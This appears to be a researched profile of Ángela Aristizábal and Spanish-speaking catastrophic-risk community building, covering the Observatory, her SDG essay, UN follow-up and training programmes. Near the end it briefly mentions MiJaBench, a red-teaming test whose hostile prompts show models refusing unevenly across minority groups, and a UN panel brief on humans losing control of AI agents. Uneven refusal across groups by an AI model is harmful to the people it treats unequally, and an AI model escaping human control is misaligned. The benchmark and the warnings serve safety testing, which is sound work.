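# Ángela Aristizábal on building an existential-risk community in Latin America and in Spanish

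## Who is Ángela Aristizábal, and what community did she help to build?

Ángela María Aristizábal is a Colombian researcher and organiser who works on global catastrophic risks and on getting more people to study them. She was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and later moved to the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a university in Mexico City, where she and a fellow Colombian ran a fellowship on the dangers of advanced AI. Alongside both jobs, she helped build a Spanish-speaking network of people concerned about global catastrophic risks.

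A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of death and destruction on a worldwide scale, such as from an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI disaster. Aristizábal's one long essay, *GCRs mitigation* (2021), adds that such an event would leave the survivors more exposed to the next shock. Existential risks are the most extreme of these risks. The usual definition, which *Extinction of the human species* takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A nuclear war that killed half the world's people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

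Most of the people in this story came to these risks through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. One wing concentrates on present problems, above all health in poor countries. Another holds to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and so worries a great deal about extinction. Posting on the movement's online forum as AmAristizabal, Aristizábal asked why longtermists, who want to prevent wars between great powers, pay so much attention to violence, while the other wing mostly passes over crime and violence in favour of health. She left the question open, but guessed that the difference came from measurement. Programmes against violence are hard to measure, so they may never beat a top-rated health charity, whereas longtermists are willing to act on rough estimates of expected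 value.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-run prospects, and it did much to make existential risk an academic subject before it closed in April 2024. Aristizábal had a new position well before then, as colleagues gave her affiliation as FHI in 2022 and ITAM in March 2023. In July 2023, *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited applications for an eight-week programme in Mexico City in January and February 2024. That is the last dated item under her name, and a web search found no online post, talk or position of hers from 2024 to 2026.

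### The Spanish-speaking network

Before 2021, Spanish speakers had made several separate attempts to build an EA community in Spain, Argentina and elsewhere. These attempts brought in people such as Pablo Melchor, who started Ayuda Efectiva, which lets donors in Spain and Latin America give to effective charities, and Juan García, who became a researcher at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to keep people fed when agriculture fails. Nobody had the job of keeping a community going, though. Organisers met online now and then, and the Argentine and Spanish groups merged their Slack workspaces, but enthusiasm faded each time.

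In the summer of 2021 Sandra Malagón and Laura González sought a grant to coordinate the network professionally, and after that it grew quickly. By late 2022 its members had organised 40 introductory fellowships (EA's standard beginners' courses), two new university groups, two camps and several translation projects. Activity on the Slack workspace had grown sevenfold since 2020. Malagón had started a hub in Mexico City and helped communities form in Chile and Colombia, and the network was about to hold its first big conference, also in Mexico City.

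The tally comes from an insider who admitted to bias, and it measures activity without showing how many people who took a course went on to work on any of the problems. Chat messages grew sevenfold, but from a nearly dormant base, so a few dozen newly active people could account for the increase. Still, the contrast with the years before the grant is hard to dismiss. Volunteers had tried much the same things and their efforts had faded, and the obvious difference in 2021 was that two people could do the work as their job.

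Aristizábal was not one of the two. González also led the translations, Jaime Andrés Fernández (later Aristizábal's partner at ITAM) led the community in Colombia, and Michelle Bruno and Claudette Salinas led the one in Mexico. In a 2022 list of notable members, colleagues described Aristizábal as an FHI researcher working on GCRs and community building, and as a mentor to the network's most promising people. Community building here means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem, rather than doing the research.

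Little is on record about what her mentoring involved, but her forum comments show a few instances of her connecting people. A scattered network needs a lot of this work, and hardly any of it gets written down. When someone asked about good causes in Colombia, she admitted that "we don't have very good answers to this question yet". She then passed on the name of a man who was starting a charity evaluator there, suggested an animal welfare group and a Brazilian counterpart to the charity evaluator GiveWell, and offered herself as a contact for anyone who wanted to start an EA project in the country. Another time, a reader mentioned animal welfare as a case worth studying, and she promised to tell an Argentine colleague who was looking for such cases.

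### The Observatory and its case

Aristizábal's clearest formal role in Spanish-language work on catastrophic risk was as an adviser to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, later renamed Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, or the Observatory). Its founders were García and Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It began as a network of specialists. Its *Estamos expandiendo nuestra red de expert@s en riesgos* called for experts to help researchers and officials foresee and prevent catastrophes. Membership was free and required an application and a conversation.

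In early 2023 the founders hired staff. In *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team*, Sevilla, JuanGarcia and colleagues (2023) presented a group mostly from Colombia and Mexico, including an anthropologist, a geologist, a food engineer and a lawyer with eleven years in the public sector. They named Aristizábal as one of several expert advisers and thanked her for comments on a draft, but it is unclear how much she shaped their case for the organisation.

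They argued that GCR research was growing in English-speaking regions but remained neglected elsewhere, and that Spanish-speaking countries offered three particular openings. The first was food. Soot from cities burning after a nuclear war, or ash from a huge volcanic eruption, could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide and starve billions. Argentina and Uruguay are among the few countries that could still feed themselves, so planning there in advance to relocate crops, grow seaweed and build greenhouses quickly might ease a global famine. The second was disease surveillance in Latin America, where proposals included dedicated biosafety bodies inside health ministries and genetic monitoring of wastewater. The third was AI regulation in Spain, which the EU had picked as a testing ground for its new rules. Helping Spain apply those rules well might influence the rest of Europe,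 and perhaps AI developers beyond it.

Some of these opportunities are stronger than others. The food proposals rest on farmland that would keep producing in a nuclear winter, and the AI proposals on early involvement in European regulation, advantages that most other places lack. The disease proposals mostly copy what better-prepared countries already do. They may well be worth pursuing, but a similar case would hold for most middle-income regions. ORCG later gave a more general reason for all three, which is that every country has to prepare because catastrophes can begin anywhere and no country can protect all of humanity alone.

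The claim about neglect also needs some care. ORCG's longer report, *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, explains why governments pay so little attention to these risks. Everyone benefits from protection against a global catastrophe, so each government is tempted to leave the effort to others, and a politician gets little credit for spending money now on an event that may not come before the next election. These incentives apply in London as much as in Bogotá, so they cannot explain why the risks would get less attention in Spanish than in English. As evidence of that gap, the report cites a US law that orders the government to assess global catastrophic risks and Britain's unusually thorough national risk register. But it also credits Norway with national efforts, so language seems to be only a rough proxy for a country's interest in these risks.

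Commenting on the announcement by Sevilla and colleagues, Vasco Grilo estimated how much each country could improve humanity's long-run prospects by fully protecting itself against these food shocks. Brazil ranked first in Latin America, ahead of Mexico and Argentina. Such estimates are guesses built on other guesses, but the result was awkward for the Observatory, whose mission covered the Spanish-speaking countries, because Brazilians speak Portuguese. The Observatory later included Brazil in its regional report, and by 2025 it wanted to run a food project there.

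### Output, doubts and money

The new team started with three months of funding, which it used to work on food risks. *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) lists what the team had produced by December of its first year: four reports, one of them with ALLFED; four academic articles, three of them accepted by journals; policy papers; and notes written with partners such as the Simon Institute, which works on long-term governance. The recap puts most emphasis on Argentina, where ORCG supported the drafting of the national disaster plan for 2024 to 2030. ORCG's chapter on extreme food catastrophes went into the working manual of one of the plan's technical commissions. This is real access for a nine-month-old organisation, but it is still some way from getting a government to stockpile seed or rehearse a response.

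A reviewer whom the team addressed as Joel raised a sharper doubt in the comments on *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. He liked the senior staff and could easily imagine the projects leading to useful policy changes, but he asked how much even a very successful version, at the 95th percentile, would reduce catastrophic risk. His impression was that the projects did not tackle the most important bottlenecks in areas such as AI and biology. He wondered whether the real value might lie in training junior staff, about which he was optimistic, or in building a Spanish-speaking movement, which he did not know how to value.

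The team's reply on Manifund described policy success, which the reviewer had already granted, and left open his question of whether that success would matter much to the overall risk. In their best-case scenario, the most promising countries would include catastrophic risks in their plans, and the team would have more partners and stable funding. They pointed to contacts who could bring them close to the EU's negotiations over its AI Act, and to a report on emerging diseases in Guatemala. They had better evidence on training, since new staff with little background in the subject had been contributing to reports within a couple of months. Sevilla and García mentored them "along with our advisers", who would include Aristizábal, though the team did not name the advisers. They acknowledged that it was "unclear whether we should prioritize more community building over other work".

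In the end, most of the money went to AI. According to Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $212,510 over two years for AI Risk Explorer, a website that gathers information on AI risk scenarios for policymakers and researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* records a further $110,000 for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. In its review of 2024, ORCG reported that it had taken part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that a former Mexican president, Ernesto Zedillo, had written a prologue to its regional report. It also reported that its AI work was funded through 2025 but its other areas were short of money. *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* (JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and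 Bas, 2024), an appeal for donations from that November, had already named this problem in its title.

By about April 2025 the shortage had become an emergency. ORCG announced that it might have to drop every project outside AI, and asked for at least $55,000 within a month to find out whether funders wanted the rest. It had three projects on offer:

- helping Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica to apply OECD guidance on emerging critical risks ($60,000 to $250,000)
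- a campaign to get extreme food catastrophes into Brazil's national risk plan ($50,000 to $85,000)
- a biosecurity workshop in Mexico ($38,000 to $78,000)

Even the lowest budgets add up to $148,000, so the minimum would have paid for one project, or two at most if the team found more money. The work at risk included food resilience, where the argument for Latin America in particular had been strongest. Donors who cared most about AI could fund AI policy in many places, but hardly anyone else was going to pay for a nuclear winter plan in Brazil.

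There is no public record of whether the appeal succeeded. In June 2026 Ulloa, one of the first staff members, still listed the Observatory as her employer on her forum profile, but she had not co-signed a post with the team since the emergency call. A profile can easily be out of date, so this is weak evidence that the organisation is still running, and even weaker evidence about its work on food and disease. The two-year grant for AI Risk Explorer dated from October 2024, so it would have run out around the end of October 2026 unless renewed.

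## How did she propose to bring catastrophic risk into development policy?

Aristizábal wanted to add the prevention of global catastrophes to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that all UN members adopted in 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. The goals cover areas such as poverty, health, schooling and climate. Each has targets and indicators, and none is legally binding. On 8 June 2021 she posted *GCRs mitigation* on the EA Forum, with the subtitle "the missing Sustainable Development Goal", and asked whether people who worry about catastrophic risk should try to shape whatever agenda follows in 2030.

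She wrote the essay in two weeks, called its contents tentative, and hoped readers would tell her whether the idea deserved more time.

She gave two reasons for writing about GCRs rather than existential risks. The first was political, since officials might start with dangers that seem urgent and familiar and get to extinction later. The second was that preventing catastrophes can be presented as necessary for goals people already have. A development official who wants to end poverty has a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bring it back, even if they don't care about humanity's long-term potential or put any special value on avoiding catastrophes.

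The essay relies mostly on the second reason. Aristizábal noted that the same logic applies beyond GCRs, to any foreseeable disaster big enough to show up in development statistics.

### What the goals leave out

Aristizábal went through the 17 goals and picked out every target or indicator that she thought could reduce global risks. She found none under education, gender equality, industry or partnerships. Most of those she found concerned climate and the environment, such as indicators for ocean acidity and fossil-fuel subsidies, and these were also the most specific. Engineered pandemics and AI were neglected.

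She called the selection very rough, and some of it is debatable. For example, she included the goal on peace and justice because researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk treat injustice as a driver of global risk, but she was unsure which injustices mattered. She also conceded that the whole agenda might count as risk reduction, since a healthier and better-educated population copes better with a crisis. Because the criterion is so loose, her table cannot measure how much attention the goals give to risk in general, but the gap on AI and engineered pandemics does not depend on the borderline cases.

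She guessed that environmental concerns entered development policy first because people could see the damage. She was somewhat encouraged that environmentalists had turned a distant, uncertain problem into things governments can count and report on, and she thought longtermists, who struggle to show progress, could learn from them.

COVID-19 was her main example. Target 3.D, one of 13 under the health goal, concerns early warning of global health risks. Aristizábal argued that poor progress on it had left all the other goals exposed. She cited estimates that the pandemic would push 71 million more people into extreme poverty, that nearly 1.6 billion children and young people were out of school by April 2020, and that immunisation programmes had stalled in around 70 countries. A philanthropist who cared about education might have done more for it by funding pandemic preparedness than by funding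 schools.

She thought the UN had its reasoning about COVID-19 backwards. On its website, the UN gave the pandemic as a reason to pursue each of its development goals. For example, it said ending poverty mattered because COVID-19 was about to push 71 million people into poverty. She saw this harm as a reason to prevent pandemics in the first place.

These figures show how much a pandemic can cost, but they are not evidence that better early warning would have stopped this one. Countries with excellent laboratories also suffered badly.

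Aristizábal also presented safety as the next step in a short history of international goals. In 1945, after two world wars, countries set up the UN to restrain themselves from fighting. In 2000 and 2015 they agreed on development goals, the second set of which was meant to stop growth from wrecking ecosystems. She suggested that after COVID-19 they might restrain themselves for the sake of safety. Her account is hopeful, but three examples are weak evidence of a trend.

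### The risk budget

Aristizábal took the idea of a "risk budget" from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord adds up all the existential risk humanity will face over its whole future and treats the total as a budget that has to last. At a hypothetical risk of 1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred centuries. To have a long future, it has to lower the risk early and keep it low. Ord therefore calls the budget "the ultimate nonrenewable resource", and Aristizábal saw the phrase as a way to explain catastrophic risk to people who already think about sustainability.

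Ord's budget suits existential risks better than GCRs. It is non-renewable because humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, whereas survivors of most global catastrophes could rebuild. Schools, for example, reopened after COVID-19. A lesser catastrophe uses up some of the budget only if it makes an existential one more likely. Aristizábal applied the idea to both kinds of risk together, although she had set existential risk aside at the start so that her argument would not depend on it.

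She then borrowed a distinction from the theory of sustainability. Natural capital means things like forests and coral reefs, and human capital means roughly what people have built up in skills and health. On the weak view of sustainability, a country may lose forest as long as it gains enough human capital to compensate. On the strong view, the two complement each other and neither can replace the other. Aristizábal proposed to treat safety as a third kind of capital, which societies cannot go on exchanging for the other two at today's rate. (She wrote that they sacrifice natural capital and security "as natural capital increases", where she presumably meant human capital.)

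She objected to today's rate of exchange, which leaves room for some exchange at a better rate, so her position is weaker than the strong view. She did not say what rate would be acceptable. It is hard to see how anyone could, because a ministry can count hectares of forest but has no comparable way to measure this year's chance of an engineered pandemic. She listed refining the risk budget as one of her next steps.

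She also applied the SDGs to a diagram by Bostrom, in which humanity is a rocket flying through a space whose three dimensions are technology, coordination and insight. She guessed that achieving the goals would push the rocket towards more coordination, and slightly towards more technology and insight. It would then steer away from a climate crisis but could still hit the other danger zones.

### Does prevention deserve the money?

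Aristizábal called prevention "foundational" to development, which could mean that a big enough catastrophe would undo progress on every other goal, or that a government which cares about schooling should move money from schools to prevention. The first claim is plainly true, but the second does not follow from it and depends on numbers she did not supply.

Here is an invented example. Each year there is a 2% chance of a pandemic that makes 1.6 billion pupils miss half a year of school each, a total of 0.8 billion pupil-years. The expected loss is 16 million pupil-years a year. A programme that cuts the risk by a twentieth, from 2% to 1.9%, saves an expected 800,000 pupil-years a year.

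Whether this is good value depends on how much the programme costs and how far it lowers the risk. At $100 million a year, each pupil-year costs $125, and at $10 billion it costs $12,500. If an ordinary school programme can add a pupil-year for $500, prevention is much cheaper in the first case and much more expensive in the second. If the $100 million programme cuts the risk by only one part in 2,000, it saves 8,000 pupil-years, at $12,500 each.

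Counting only schooling understates Aristizábal's case, because the same money would also protect people from poverty, hunger and disease. But governments closed the schools, and a good plan for keeping them open might save many of those pupil-years more cheaply than stopping the virus.

The case is harder to make for AI. Epidemics have a long history, and health ministries know roughly what a laboratory costs. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, or can say with much confidence what an effective programme would cost or how much it would lower the risk. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that ever more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His warning is a good reason to worry, but it includes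 no probability or price for a finance ministry to use. One could argue that the stakes are so high that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth paying for, but if those stakes are humanity's whole future, this is the longtermist argument that Aristizábal had hoped not to rely on.

### Objections, hers and her readers'

Aristizábal described taking an idea to the UN as "the first obvious idea that someone interested in anything would have", and then listed reasons why it might be a bad one.

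One objection is that the goals are not binding. She replied that they still let people embarrass a government that falls behind. Later experience gives this only limited support. Governments report on their own progress at the UN's yearly forum on the goals, and had presented 437 of these reviews by July 2026. But nobody has to check the reviews against independent data, and the United States, Haiti and Myanmar have never presented one, according to CIVICUS Lens' *SDGs* (2026), an article from a civil-society alliance. It is hard to embarrass a government that presents no review, and the absence of the United States matters for AI risk because several of the leading AI developers are American.

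She had no real answer to the concern that some risks may be too urgent to leave to a voluntary agenda that starts after 2030, and she allowed that binding rules might suit them better. She also doubted that one framework could cover problems as different as AI safety and bioweapons. Some risks might fit better under criminal law, but she pointed out that the SDGs already include preventing some crimes, and she saw value in stating a positive aim.

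The G20, the OECD or local governments might also be better forums than the UN. Aristizábal had picked the SDGs mainly because they were popular and global. The Observatory, which she later advised, has worked mostly through national plans and OECD guidance. A reader, Ramiro, supported her choice, commenting that companies and governments turn to the SDGs when they want to signal virtue, so whatever is on the list gets attention. She agreed that this was worth using, but wondered how far the goals were merely symbolic. She had already listed, as a question for further research, whether the goals change what countries do or reflect what they were doing anyway, and guessed that both were true. A new goal that only reflected existing efforts would do very little about AI or engineered pandemics.

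People who fear catastrophes might also sacrifice more present welfare for safety than development circles would accept. She thought such conflicts were no deeper than those already present among the SDGs, as when protecting ocean life competes with ending hunger. She seemed more troubled by distrust of security as a subject. It is already hard to get disarmament included in the SDGs, even though nuclear weapons are a familiar topic at the UN, so it could be harder still for less familiar risks. She wondered whether development circles see security as narrow-minded or right-wing, a way of treating symptoms rather than causes, as in disputes over whether to fund police or schools.

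Another reader, fmoreno, discussed this from a Latin American point of view. fmoreno wrote that violence had become too much of a right-wing issue, partly because rich countries have so little of it, yet the rule of law is the most basic precondition for social development. Aristizábal agreed, and mentioned the crime and violence programmes of J-PAL and IPA, two organisations that test ways of reducing poverty. When someone later asked how cost-effective such programmes are, nobody in the thread had an estimate. Both fmoreno's argument about violence and Aristizábal's about catastrophes appeal to a precondition for development. Development has several preconditions, so this kind of argument can't show which of them should get the money.

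fmoreno also suggested adding information hazards to the objections, meaning the danger that true information helps someone to do harm. The comment did not elaborate, but public indicators on engineered pandemics could, for instance, show an attacker which countries are least prepared. Aristizábal promised to add the point, though her list still lacks it.

The remaining objection she raised was that some people see the SDGs as a top-down, "Eurocentric" strategy, and she did not answer it. She came no closer in the essay to asking whose perspective shapes the agenda. Aristizábal argued from development policy throughout and made no explicit case for Latin America, which comes up only in the comments.

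The essay's clearest recorded practical use is in recruitment. In September 2022, Eyad Mohamed Ali commented that he had based a discussion event on it for a group interested in the SDGs, and that the discussion had drawn them towards EA.

### What the UN has done since

Since 2021 the UN has taken up several of the concerns in the essay, though mostly outside the SDGs. Nothing on record suggests that Aristizábal influenced any of this.

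In September 2024 UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them to consider people not yet born, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026). It has little practical support so far. The Secretary-General proposed a special envoy for future generations, but governments agreed only to "take note" of the proposal, according to the United Nations' tracking page, *Paragraph 32(a)*. Officials have prepared terms of reference and a budget for the post. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, found it still empty in August 2026, although the UN was planning a network of staff to bring long-term thinking into its agencies. Governments will review their progress in 2028, according to SOIF's *One year in practice*, a handbook on carrying out the declaration. In June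 2026 the General Assembly also voted 153 to 1 to declare 2027 to 2036 a decade of strengthening peace for future generations. It left the costs to voluntary contributions, according to Xinhua's *UNGA proclaims 2027-2036 as Int'l Decade of Strengthening of Peace* (2026).

Diplomats have come close to Aristizábal's reasoning on pandemics. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but by July 2026 they had not finished its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them. That month negotiators circulated the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft declaration for a September meeting of world leaders. It calls health a precondition for sustainable development, lists early warning among the things global health security depends on, and acknowledges that the world is "still insufficiently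 prepared".

Aristizábal suggested studying how scientific bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change feed into the SDGs, so that risk researchers could copy them. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. It has 40 members and a mandate that excludes military uses, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a first brief on the danger of humans losing control of AI agents. In the panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, its members warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

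Governments held a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that same month and will hold a second in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that they still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance. They are only talking for now, but they started without waiting for a post-2030 agenda.

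That agenda is still open. Koehler (2026), in *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030*, expects formal negotiations to begin in the General Assembly in autumn 2027, and informal discussions are under way. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that only 36% of the 139 existing targets with enough data were on track or making moderate progress, and that 15% had gone backwards, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for accelerating progress toward 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development* (2026).

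Even climate, Aristizábal's example of a risk already established in development policy, is now contested. CIVICUS Lens reported that governments at the July forum voted 82 to 54 to delete a reference to an earlier agreement on moving away from fossil fuels. Uruguay proposed the deletion on behalf of a large group of developing countries and China, saying that the forum should not mention specific climate initiatives. Brazil and Colombia defended the agreement, so Latin America had no common position on climate.

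*No Need for New Goals* (Elsässer and Oo, 2026) favours keeping the existing goals after 2030 and creating institutions that would deliver them. Mark Lawrence, a director of the Research Institute for Sustainability in Germany, writes in the institute's *The Post-2030 Agenda* (2026) that he finds it hard to imagine a serious agenda that ignores the opportunities and risks of AI. If governments keep the present 17 goals and don't add one for catastrophic risk, anyone pursuing Aristizábal's idea will have to work through existing targets such as 3.D.

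## Why work in Spanish, and what are the dangers of working only in Spanish?

Aristizábal gave her reasons for working in Spanish in a single comment on the EA Forum, replying to Simón Ruiz-Martínez, who teaches at the Universidad Pontificia Bolivariana (UPB) in Medellín, Colombia. In *¿Por qué escribir en español?* ("Why write in Spanish?"), posted on 26 January 2023, he pointed out that the forum had fewer than five posts in Spanish and asked for more. He also announced that UPB would soon invite academic articles on cost-effectiveness and its place in Latin American policy.

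Replying in Spanish as AmAristizabal, she said that in her experience demand for Spanish content was high, and even short, simple articles could fill an important gap. She suggested workshops where people could practise original writing, and said universities like UPB would be a good place to experiment. She urged new writers to read a lot of EA material, absorb the English-speaking community's communication norms, learn to use and criticise them, and bring that community new ways of communicating. She warned that promoting Spanish content without enough contact with the English-speaking world could produce two isolated communities, one with far more money and decision-making power. She therefore thought it important to define clearly the spaces for each language, and mentioned proposals for multilingual options on the forum.

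Translation alone cannot do all this, because it mostly carries ideas one way. A student in Medellín can read what people in Oxford think, but people in Oxford hear nothing back, and the student gets no practice in making an argument. Ruiz-Martínez also raised the problem of credibility. Academics in his city were indifferent to EA because it looked foreign, and they asked why its agenda should matter next to the region's own political and social problems. He had few original publications to show them, and more translations would not have helped much.

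The evidence for high demand is mostly Aristizábal's own experience, but a gap in supply is easier to show. One reader, not a native Spanish speaker, offered to bet anyone $20 over who could write the better article in Spanish on any EA topic that nobody had yet covered in the language. The suggested topics included some of the most basic in EA, such as a one-minute pitch on the risks of AI and Peter Singer's argument that letting distant children die is like walking past one who is drowning.

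Another commenter, Agustín, from the student group at the Universidad Católica de Chile, worried that someone who writes in Spanish instead of English may lose many of the people who could have used the work. He suggested bilingual posts, English digests of the best Spanish ones, and perhaps a Spanish section of the forum. He struggled to think of many topics that mattered only to Spanish speakers. Ruiz-Martínez agreed that nobody should write in Spanish for its own sake. Aristizábal's own long essay, on the SDGs, is in English.

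### Learning the norms and changing them

Aristizábal wanted newcomers both to absorb the norms of the English-speaking community and to change them. Another reader of the post put more weight on change. He or she had told students at a retreat in Bogotá to apply EA's principles to the realities they knew and come up with new priorities, rather than carry over those set in the United States or Europe.

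It helps critics to learn the norms first, because insiders then find them harder to dismiss. But the people who finish months of reading in someone else's idiom will mostly be those who already like it, and many of those with the sharpest objections will have left. The community with the money also gets to decide which criticisms to take seriously. Aristizábal saw the imbalance, but more contact alone does not correct it.

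In 2022, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which later became the Observatory, ran an essay contest with prizes of up to €1,000. It hoped to encourage talent and Spanish-language content, according to its announcement, *Concurso de ensayos sobre Riesgos Catastróficos Globales en Español*. In *Results of a Spanish-speaking essay contest about Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sevilla (2022) reported 141 valid entries, though he had expected twenty-odd. He listed Aristizábal as part of the organisation's team and thanked her, among many others, for support and help with promotion.

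The contest cost about $10,000, or $70 an essay. But the judges discarded 103 entries as irrelevant, very badly argued, nearly empty or spam, and picked only 11 finalists, at a cost of about $900 each. Visits to the website rose from under 200 in January and February to 39,377 over the next three months, mostly from countries where EA had hardly any presence, such as the Dominican Republic and Guatemala. This traffic suggests demand, although some entrants had clearly written their text for another purpose and submitted it hoping for a prize. Forty-five entries had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and only five were about AI.

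Many essays blamed human greed and the failures of capitalism. Sevilla thought most of these were poorly argued and that more people should take an introductory economics class. About four entries claimed that a collapse tied to capitalism was already under way. He found this simplistic, but candidly admitted that he might be dismissing it only because he did not know the school of thought. His admission shows how hard Aristizábal's proposal is to carry out, because judges trained in English-speaking norms may struggle to tell an unfamiliar tradition from a bad argument.

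Santiago Ramírez Sáenz won first prize for a critical review of an English-language paper on defences against human extinction. He had learned an English-language framework well enough to criticise it, which is close to what Aristizábal would later recommend. But the organisers published the winning essays in Spanish, so the people best placed to answer his criticism may never have seen it.

A better example of influence in the other direction comes from Brazil. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (egertonneto, 2026) borrows the Brazilian modernists' idea of *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, in which artists digest foreign influences and make something of their own, rather than imitating or rejecting them. The paper applies this idea to MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás. Its makers used a standard method, attacking a model with hostile prompts,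 to test requests in English and Portuguese aimed at different minority groups. They found that how readily a model refuses can change sharply with the group. AI developers anywhere can use that result, and native speakers are well placed to produce more like it, but Spanish has no safety benchmark on this scale.

The same survey of the region found that its AI safety programmes depend mostly on foreign donors connected with EA, which makes local institutions wary of becoming tools for someone else's agenda. A Spanish-speaking community funded from abroad seems unlikely to be completely isolated. But it could easily stay in close touch with its funders and still have little say in their decisions.

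### What the Spanish-language programmes achieved

Little is public about what the translation project led by Laura González produced. The best-documented collection of translations is AltruismoEficaz.net, which the translation group Tlön launched in March 2025 with funding from Open Philanthropy. It holds over 650,000 translated words, including the EA Handbook, according to *Announcing AltruismoEficaz.net*. Tlön planned to add two to four articles a month and to translate important new work within a week of its publication in English. Tlön thanked González for feedback but did not say that the site grew out of her project.

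A conference on global catastrophic risks took place entirely in Spanish on 14 and 15 February 2024 at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). According to Sandra Malagón's report, *Reflecting on the First Conference on Global Catastrophic Risks for Spanish Speakers*, the organisers were the university's Faculty of Sciences, the Human Rights Commission, the Observatory and Carreras con Impacto ("Careers with Impact"), a training programme for students. About 80 people attended. The organisers wanted UNAM students to make careers in the subject, and they recorded the talks because they hoped to generate original content in Spanish. No source mentions Aristizábal having a role in the conference or in Carreras con Impacto.

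Carreras con Impacto published the most detailed figures of any of these projects. *Carreras con Impacto* (SMalagon, Alvarado and colleagues, August 2024) reports 1,449 applications for its online courses, an eight-hour introduction and a sixteen-hour course on catastrophic risks. The organisers accepted 351 people, and 67% completed the programme, which would be about 236. Students then submitted 62 project proposals, and the organisers chose ten for 14 weeks of mentoring, at ten hours or more a week.

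The ten projects included a replication of research on the inner workings of language models, a podcast on law and catastrophic risk, and a plan for feeding young children in Bihar, India, which is hard to count as work on catastrophic risk. The organisers published the projects in Spanish and English, and some students chose to present in English to reach more people. This is roughly the two-way contact Aristizábal had asked for.

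By the time of the report, two of the students had co-founded a Colombian AI safety group, and one of them had got into a technical training camp. Another student had won a place on a genomics course in Costa Rica, and the podcaster had decided to study international law. These are good signs for people early in their careers, but most are places on further courses, and none is a job.

According to the report, 72.7% of the mentored students said they would not have done their project without the programme, and 63.6% said they would not have learned about catastrophic risks or how to choose between causes. These percentages fit eight and seven people out of eleven. The students were also judging their own alternatives just after months of free help, and the organisers had picked them from a large pool for their promise, so some might have found another way into the field.

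An older count came closer to measuring effects on careers. Carreras con Impacto had run twice in 2022, in Mexico and Colombia, at a total cost of about $90,000. Sevilla estimated that about eight participants had changed careers or won grants from EA organisations because of those rounds, which comes to around $11,000 each. This was the right outcome to count, but Sevilla was close to the programme and did not explain how he had estimated what would have happened without it. When the 2024 report came out, a reader, Melanie Brennan, asked for a follow-up in six to twelve months to see the longer-term effects. The list of posts on the EA Forum's *Effective altruism in Spanish* page, which runs to June 2026, includes no such follow-up.

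### Training in AI safety

The newer Spanish-language projects are mostly about AI. In June 2025, a group of Latin Americans launched a regional network, LANAIS, because they saw that AI safety efforts in the region were "often isolated, underfunded, or disconnected from the global conversation" (*LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety kick-off*). This was close to what Aristizábal had feared in her comment two years earlier.

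Much of the activity in Spain involves Osmani Redondo, an organiser at EA Madrid who posts as Osmani. In *Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter*, Osmani (2026) wrote that there was very little rigorous material on the subject in Spanish and committed to three months of weekly posts. The newsletter led her to join RiesgosIA.org, a catalogue that arranges 118 AI risks like a periodic table (*Introducing RiesgosIA.org*). In February and March 2026, she and Angel Tenorio, who is in Mexico, taught an online course on the basics of AI safety, which *ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish edition* advertised to Spanish speakers of any level. IAS, a Spanish-speaking AI safety community that already met online every month, held its first in-person meeting in Madrid that April. The programme listed Guillem Bas of the Observatory among the speakers (*First In-Person Event of IAS (Spanish-speaking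 AI Safety Community)*).

In January 2026 Osmani argued that an English-only field creates "real talent bottlenecks", but she gave no figures. She was outlining a post she planned to write, in a comment on Tremlett and Cheng (2026), *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?*. *How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration*, a forum question about interpreters, asked whether anyone had measured the effect, and it seems nobody has.

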